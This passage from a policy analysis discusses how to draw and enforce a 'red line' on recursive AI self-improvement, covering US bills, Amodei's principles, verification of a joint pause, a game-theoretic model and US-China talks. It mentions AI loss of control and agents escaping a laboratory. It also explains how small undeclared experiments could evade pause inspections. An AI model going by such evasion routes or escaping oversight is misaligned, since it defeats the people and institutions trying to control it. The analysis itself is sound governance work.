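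By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well. Under the new principles, which Lifland quotes, a company would have to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever it began training the model or using it internally. It would also have to publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.

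The embedded evaluators matter most for RSI, because much of the evidence about it comes from a company's daily work. Leicht's *Send Them In* similarly argues for overseeing companies continuously instead of judging one model at a time. Many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up training, and the time to intervene may be long before release.

The remaining principle concerns the overall pace of AI development. In September Amodei suggested either limiting the computing power used for capabilities research or blocking models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei now prefers the second method, with a qualified agency in charge. Parekh says this is because it rewards companies for making their models safer instead of only slowing the companies down. Parekh also points out that this principle and the power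 to block training together come close to a licence to train.

Lifland would rather cap research computing. An agency can measure computing power much more easily than it can measure whether safety has kept up with capability, which nobody can yet do very well. The thresholds would give companies a better incentive if the agency could judge safety reliably. Until it can, a company could focus on persuading the agency, so the cap seems safer. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable given the state of the science, but still supports the power to block because the alternative is to trust the companies.

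Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, which would leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and supports Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. Liability would give companies a reason to look for dangers that the law's thresholds miss, but it would do little to prevent a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

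### Which line each text adopts

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Line relevant to RSI | What happens at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | None; requires plans for internal use and loss of control | Incident reports; fines for breaking the rules |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None; similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 |
| EU Code of Practice | In use; companies choose whether to sign | Capability thresholds that each company sets | The company may not proceed |
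| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Introduced, not passed | Research tests and AI's share of the work, without thresholds | Nothing further |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced, not passed | Loss of control | The government can order a slowdown or shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced, not passed | The company's own thresholds, which auditors review | Depends on the auditors' powers |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed, not passed | General ability at or above human level | Ban, dissolution and prison |
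| Amodei's principles | Outline only | Capability thresholds and a waiting period | An agency can block training, use or release |

None of these texts uses an acceleration factor, although Anthropic and OpenAI both have one in their own frameworks. None requires an audit of whether staff understand their agents' work. Several use computing power or its cost to decide which models the rules cover, but none caps it. Lawmakers have mostly chosen familiar tools such as incident reports, product tests and emergency orders. These work best when harm comes from a particular product and are less suited to a change in how fast a company does its research.

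### Monitoring first or prohibition first

Supporters of monitoring first argue that nobody yet knows where the line should be. Amodei made this case about the 2025 laws, which Anthropic supported. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, and a detailed law might have imposed pointless requirements while missing the real dangers. Disclosure would provide the evidence for a more precise law later. Monitoring also does little harm if the fears turn out to be wrong, and members of both parties can support it. Whitesides argues that Washington is "essentially flying blind" on how quickly companies are handing AI research over to machines.

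Supporters of prohibition answer that by the time monitoring produces a clear result, it may be too late to pass a law. The FRONTIER Act was introduced seven weeks after the Great American AI Act draft, a pace the forum post calls fast for Congress, but the bill still has to pass both houses. Positions can also become outdated quickly. In June, Amodei warned against getting "ahead of ourselves" with measures harsher than testing and blocking releases, but five months later he called for a legal speed limit.

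In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Anthropic has removed its commitment to pause, which supports the office's distrust of voluntary restraint. A legal prohibition would at least be harder to change than a company's policy.

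Both sides have a point, and a better bill would combine the two existing ones. The Monitoring Act has the right indicators but lacks the Kill Switch Act's power to act, and the Kill Switch Act has no indicator of self-improvement. A combined bill could require every frontier developer to report how much research AI does without human review, and let the government order a slowdown if the figure passed a set level or the company refused to report. Congress would still have to choose the level now, with poor evidence, but a mistake would do much less damage than one in a permanent ban with prison sentences.

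### The Trump administration and the next Congress

President Trump has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models, with early government access to those with advanced hacking abilities. Dave Kasten, a policy specialist quoted in Transformer, called the scheme's 30-day review period a reasonable compromise but asked what the government would learn about internal use. Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it. In such a case, a review before release would come about a month too late for a red line on RSI.

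Trump has resisted calls for greater oversight, even from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Cappelletti. The administration mainly argues that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Trump's tone on the risks softened in the autumn, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

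The administration can already act against some models without a new law, and has sometimes done so forcefully. Lieu said that the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Politico reports that the sudden restrictions worried other governments, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch". Companies can't know in advance what will trigger such action. A published red line would be more predictable for them and safer for the public.

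The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. To enact a federal red line, they would still need Trump to change his mind and sign it, or many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majority in each house that overrides a veto.

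## Agreeing on a line between rival companies and countries

A federal red line on recursive self-improvement (RSI) would bind only the companies that American law can reach. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That lead limits how much time the United States can gain by slowing down alone. If the lead is nine months and American companies drop to half speed, Chinese companies catch up after 18 months, by which time the Americans have made nine months' progress instead of 18. If the Americans stop completely, Chinese companies catch up after nine months. The delay is nine months in both cases, the same as the lead, whereas Amodei hoped for a delay of one or two years.

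The calculation assumes that Chinese companies keep up their pace. They might slow down too, since the leader would be giving them fewer new models and published methods to learn from. The lead is still a rough guide to how long one country can hold back without falling behind. A single company could hold back for even less time, because its American rivals are only a few months behind.

### Anthropic's conditions for a joint pause

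Anthropic was the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions. Each would need to be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides.

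Holding rival companies to "the same conditions" is hard when the line is measured against each company's own past. Suppose the line is an acceleration factor of 2. A company that has gone from 15 points a year on a capabilities index to 30 must stop. A rival that has gone from 20 points to 28, a factor of 1.4, may continue even though it is improving almost as fast. A shared line therefore needs a common baseline, or an absolute limit that doesn't depend on each company's past. The companies' own thresholds lack both, since Anthropic's is a factor of 2 and OpenAI's is a factor of 5, measured against different years.

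Whether a pause ever starts or ends can depend on who makes the decision. If every party must agree to start a pause, the company about to take the lead can block it. Requiring the same agreement to end the pause lets any party that benefits from the delay prolong it. An independent panel would avoid both problems, but governments would have to give it power over an industry they consider vital to their security.

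*Coordinated Pausing*, which predates the current alarm about RSI, proposes that frontier developers pause together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the survey asked what developers should do, and a company can agree that it should pause while doubting that its rivals would.

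### What a rival could check

Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as a precedent for verification. Under the treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's countries destroy missiles. A data centre is large, like a missile silo, but a silo has one purpose and stays in one place, while the same chips can train a model, serve customers or run research experiments. Anthropic adds that the temptation to cheat is enormous, because whoever secretly continues during a pause could take the lead. It expects even detection, which it treats as a lower standard than verification, to be much harder for AI than for other technologies.

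Research is harder to detect than training. A frontier training run occupies many chips for months, so data-centre inspectors have a good chance of noticing it, but a research experiment can be much smaller. The 16 chips that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep undeclared can perform about 10²² floating-point operations in a week, so they could finish an experiment of 10²⁰ in under two hours. An agent writing research code also looks much like a customer's agent writing other code. Once researchers have found a better training method, they can keep it in a short document, or remember it, until the pause ends.

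The candidate lines therefore differ in how much access a rival would need.

| Access | What a rival could check | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public information and chip sales | Roughly how much computing power a country has; the pace of released models | What the chips are doing; unreleased models |
| Inspectors at data centres | Caps on large training runs | Small experiments, hidden sites and better methods |
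| Evaluators inside companies | Waiting periods, human approval, AI's share of the work, research computing and staff's understanding | Work at a secret site or at another organisation |

Self-sustaining improvement isn't in the table because even the company concerned can't yet measure it well. The lines closest to RSI need evaluators inside companies, and American companies could accept the same independent evaluators without showing their secrets to each other. It's hard to imagine Washington or Beijing letting the other's inspectors read the logs of its best laboratory. So a line agreed between the two countries would probably have to start with chips and large training runs, even though these are poor measures of self-improvement.

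Another advantage of chips is that few companies make them. Goldstein (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that enforcing a pause would require controlling the supply chain and placing physical checks on the hardware. Taiwan's TSMC dominates manufacturing, so inspectors could in principle count advanced chips as they leave the factory.

*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, is more pessimistic. It notes that thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source groups also develop AI, and that no pause could cover them all. This objection is much stronger against a ban on research than against a cap on frontier training, which few of those groups can afford. The analysis also notes that in May 2026 the US Department of Defense agreed to put eight technology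 companies' AI on its classified networks, where foreign inspectors could not see it.

Fudan University's other objection is that negotiations may take too long. Developers now update their models every few months or weeks, so several generations could pass before negotiators reached an agreement, and the capabilities they set out to limit would have changed. Negotiators could avoid some of this problem by limiting things that change slowly, such as the number of days a company must wait before using a new model. They would still be too late if a company completed several generations before they signed an agreement.

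### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of frontier developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They said that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no way to slow the whole frontier. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they did not ask any company to slow down at the time.

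The list of signatories had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous, when akrolsmir (2026) copied it on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier*. By 2 August it had 1,324, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. The signatories include Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

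Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces an early count by company.

| Company | Signatories | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The shares are based on LinkedIn headcounts, which include staff who don't work on research, so they are a poor measure of researchers' opinions. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. Mowshowitz thought the absence of xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuous.

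Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI wrote that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. OpenAI also joined 235 companies in a letter defending open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The two positions are compatible today, but they could conflict if a developer released the weights of a model that could do AI research, because anyone with enough chips could then continue that research during a pause.

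Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was still "softpedaling". Soares welcomed its warning that AI could advance beyond anyone's ability to control it, but objected that it opened with AI's benefits. Soares argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapse was small or very large. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. Because the wording is mild, someone who wants to stop next month and someone who only wants a plan for stopping could both sign. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence of worry but little evidence of where the signatories would draw a line.

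Two months later, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei was more positive, writing that the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Such evaluators could later check whether companies keep to a shared line, but under the accord each company still polices itself.

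American companies can't simply agree on a line among themselves, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products could violate competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. So the US government would have a role even in a voluntary pause.

### Two parties and a button

Axios describes the companies' situation as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both stopped. Conitzer, a game theorist, tested that description in November 2026 with a simple model. Two parties, either companies or countries, each decide whether to start RSI. A party gains 1 if it starts and nothing if only the other does. Each RSI process causes expected damage r to both parties.

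The table shows the result for one party. In the first four columns of numbers, two processes do twice the expected damage of one. In the last column, the second process adds no risk, which would be true if RSI either always ended in disaster or never did.

| What happens | Formula if risks add up | r = 1/4 | r = 3/4 | r = 3/2 | r = 3/2, risks don't add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2r | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
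| Only this party starts | 1 − r | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Only the other starts | −r | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When r is 1/4, each party should start whatever the other does, and both end up better off than if neither had started, so a pause would be a mistake. When r is 3/4, each should still start, but both end up with −1/2 instead of the 0 they would have had if neither had started. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which occurs for any r between 1/2 and 1 when risks add up. When r is 3/2, starting hurts the party that does it, so each should hold back even if the other goes ahead.

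The last column is different because the best choice depends on what the other party does. If the other holds back, starting lowers a party's payoff by 1/2. If the other starts, the damage will happen anyway, and joining in raises the payoff from −3/2 to −1/2. It is therefore stable for both to hold back, and also for both to start. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone helps.

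Conitzer compares rival AI companies to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Either would give up candles if they lived there alone, but if one lights candles anyway, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. Conitzer suspects people would end up in this situation only by habit, after years of safely lighting much smaller candles, and that AI companies may be doing something similar.

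The truth probably lies between the two extremes. If a second process added half as much risk as the first, the parties would face a prisoner's dilemma for r between 2/3 and 1, and a stag hunt for r between 1 and 2. For r above 2, each party would do better to hold back whatever the other did.

The agreement the parties need depends on which game they are in. In the prisoner's dilemma with r at 3/4, a company that knows its rival has stopped still gains 1/4 by starting, so the agreement needs a penalty larger than that gain as well as inspections. In the stag hunt, a company that is sure its rival has stopped has no reason to cheat, so reliable inspections could be enough.

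Inspections don't have to be perfect, either. In the stag hunt with r at 3/2, starting always yields −1/2, and holding back yields −3/2 times the probability that the other party starts. Holding back is therefore better if that probability is below one third. If r were 10, the threshold would be 90%. The common argument that a rival will build the technology anyway is thus weakest for people who believe the danger is very large, since they should hold back even when they are fairly sure that the rival will start.

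The model leaves out some of what worries governments. If a rival's success also reduced the payoff of the party that held back by a further 1, for example through lost power, the one-third limit would fall to one fifth. The model also assumes the same r for both parties, but a company that puts r at 1/4 will start whatever its rival does, and better inspections won't stop it. Conitzer also treats starting RSI as a single decision, whereas companies move into it gradually. A clearly defined red line would turn that gradual process into a definite decision, which is a good argument for drawing a line even if its exact position is somewhat arbitrary.

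### Stopping together or stopping first

Anthropic will stop only if others stop too, because it expects that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads. Amodei also rejects a general stop, largely because he fears that authoritarian states would develop advanced AI first. But he makes one exception in his November essay, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

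Lifland would reverse the order. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if talks failed and the Chinese government seemed set on racing to superintelligence. Even then, he would have the United States go as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down too. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, an American lead of 6 to 12 months is too short, and an agreement with China is necessary whoever stops first.

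A pause is a more convincing signal than an essay because the side that pauses gives up progress. In a stag hunt, a pause could persuade the other side that holding back is safe. In a prisoner's dilemma, the other side would welcome the pause and keep developing. Lifland's plan limits the loss by allowing development to resume. But the United States would then have a smaller lead, and Amodei could reply that the original lead made a careful pace possible.

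The case for pausing first is stronger for a country than for a company. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI or Google would soon take the lead, and Beijing would learn almost nothing about American intentions. It would learn a great deal if every American developer paused. Häggström argues that a company should stop regardless of its rivals. His argument depends on how likely that company's own work is to cause a disaster, not on the signal that stopping would send, and his real disagreement with Amodei is over that likelihood.

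Others doubt there is much to stop. Fudan University's analysis cites the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who argued that Anthropic's evidence shows faster programming under human supervision, which is very different from autonomous self-improvement. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that RSI is a long way off because of physical limits and the weaknesses of language models. In Conitzer's terms, both would see little reason to give up the benefits. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, which weakens the claim that only programming is faster but doesn't show that full RSI is near.

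### Suspicion of commercial motives

Many critics think the leading companies want a pause because it would benefit them. Fudan University points to the timing of Anthropic's warning about RSI. On 1 June, a week after investors valued it at $965 billion, Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. It published the warning three days later and released two new models on 9 June. The figures that support its case for caution also show investors how far ahead it is. A pause would raise barriers to new competitors, and Anthropic made no firm commitment to slow its own work.

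Similar suspicions are common in the United States. Fudan University reports that Altman had earlier accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", and that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of wanting the government to protect its position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic.

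Karpf's most useful criticism is that evaluators need government backing. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to fail as Arthur Andersen did when it audited Enron and didn't stop the fraud. If they earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the companies they evaluate. The METR team member who had turned down a job at Anthropic shows that the worry is realistic. A shared line would depend on such evaluators even more, because a rival would have to trust them too.

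The timing alone doesn't prove much. Conitzer wonders whether any company would advertise the damage its product could do, and believes that many employees who raise the alarm are entirely sincere. OpenAI's endorsement of *Pacing the Frontier* is also hard to explain as a favour to its main competitor, though the two companies could still share an interest in keeping newcomers out. The sensible response is to judge a proposed line by whom it restricts. A rule that barred a leading company from using its own best model for research would be much more convincing than one that mainly restricted customers and smaller rivals.

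### Washington and Beijing

In his September essay, Amodei asked for both cooperation with China and continued limits on its access to advanced chips. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he also called for action against chip smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Cooperation is hard to combine with these restrictions. Amodei argues that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, and Anthropic has argued in a paper about the AI race in 2028 that democracies must lead. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that a joint pause was meant to keep China in second place.

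Chinese officials objected to Amodei's terms. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. Trump wasn't interested in slowing down either, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". But the same article reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, so the objection to Amodei's terms doesn't mean that Chinese officials see no danger.

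Researchers at Fudan University doubt that either the United States or China will hold back. They argue that the major powers treat rapid progress in AI as a matter of national security, and that a pause agreed among companies doesn't account for this. They also ask why Anthropic, which reportedly sent engineers to help the US National Security Agency with offensive hacking, should be trusted to lead a global effort. They expect such initiatives to become tools in the competition between states unless states enforce them. Their criticism is of pauses led by companies, and they read Anthropic's own conditions as requiring both the United States and China to take part.

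The form of a limit would affect how fair it looked to China. Suppose American companies have five times as many chips as Chinese ones. Letting both sides use 15% of their computing power for research would preserve the fivefold advantage, while holding both to the same absolute amount would remove it, at least for research computing. China would prefer the absolute limit and the United States the percentage limit. A waiting period partly avoids this dispute, since 60 days is the same for everyone, but it disadvantages the leader more if the follower can keep catching up in the meantime.

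The American and Chinese governments have at least agreed to talk. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, had urged them to use a September meeting to discuss loss of control and begin considering how to moderate the speed of development, though it did not expect a treaty. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced on 26 September that Xi Jinping's visit to Washington had produced an AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as short on breakthroughs, but reports that Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

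ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments. Both describe a dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents. The channel could be valuable if AI agents escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other. But like the American laws on incident reporting, it would not cover a company that handed its research over to AI without an accident.
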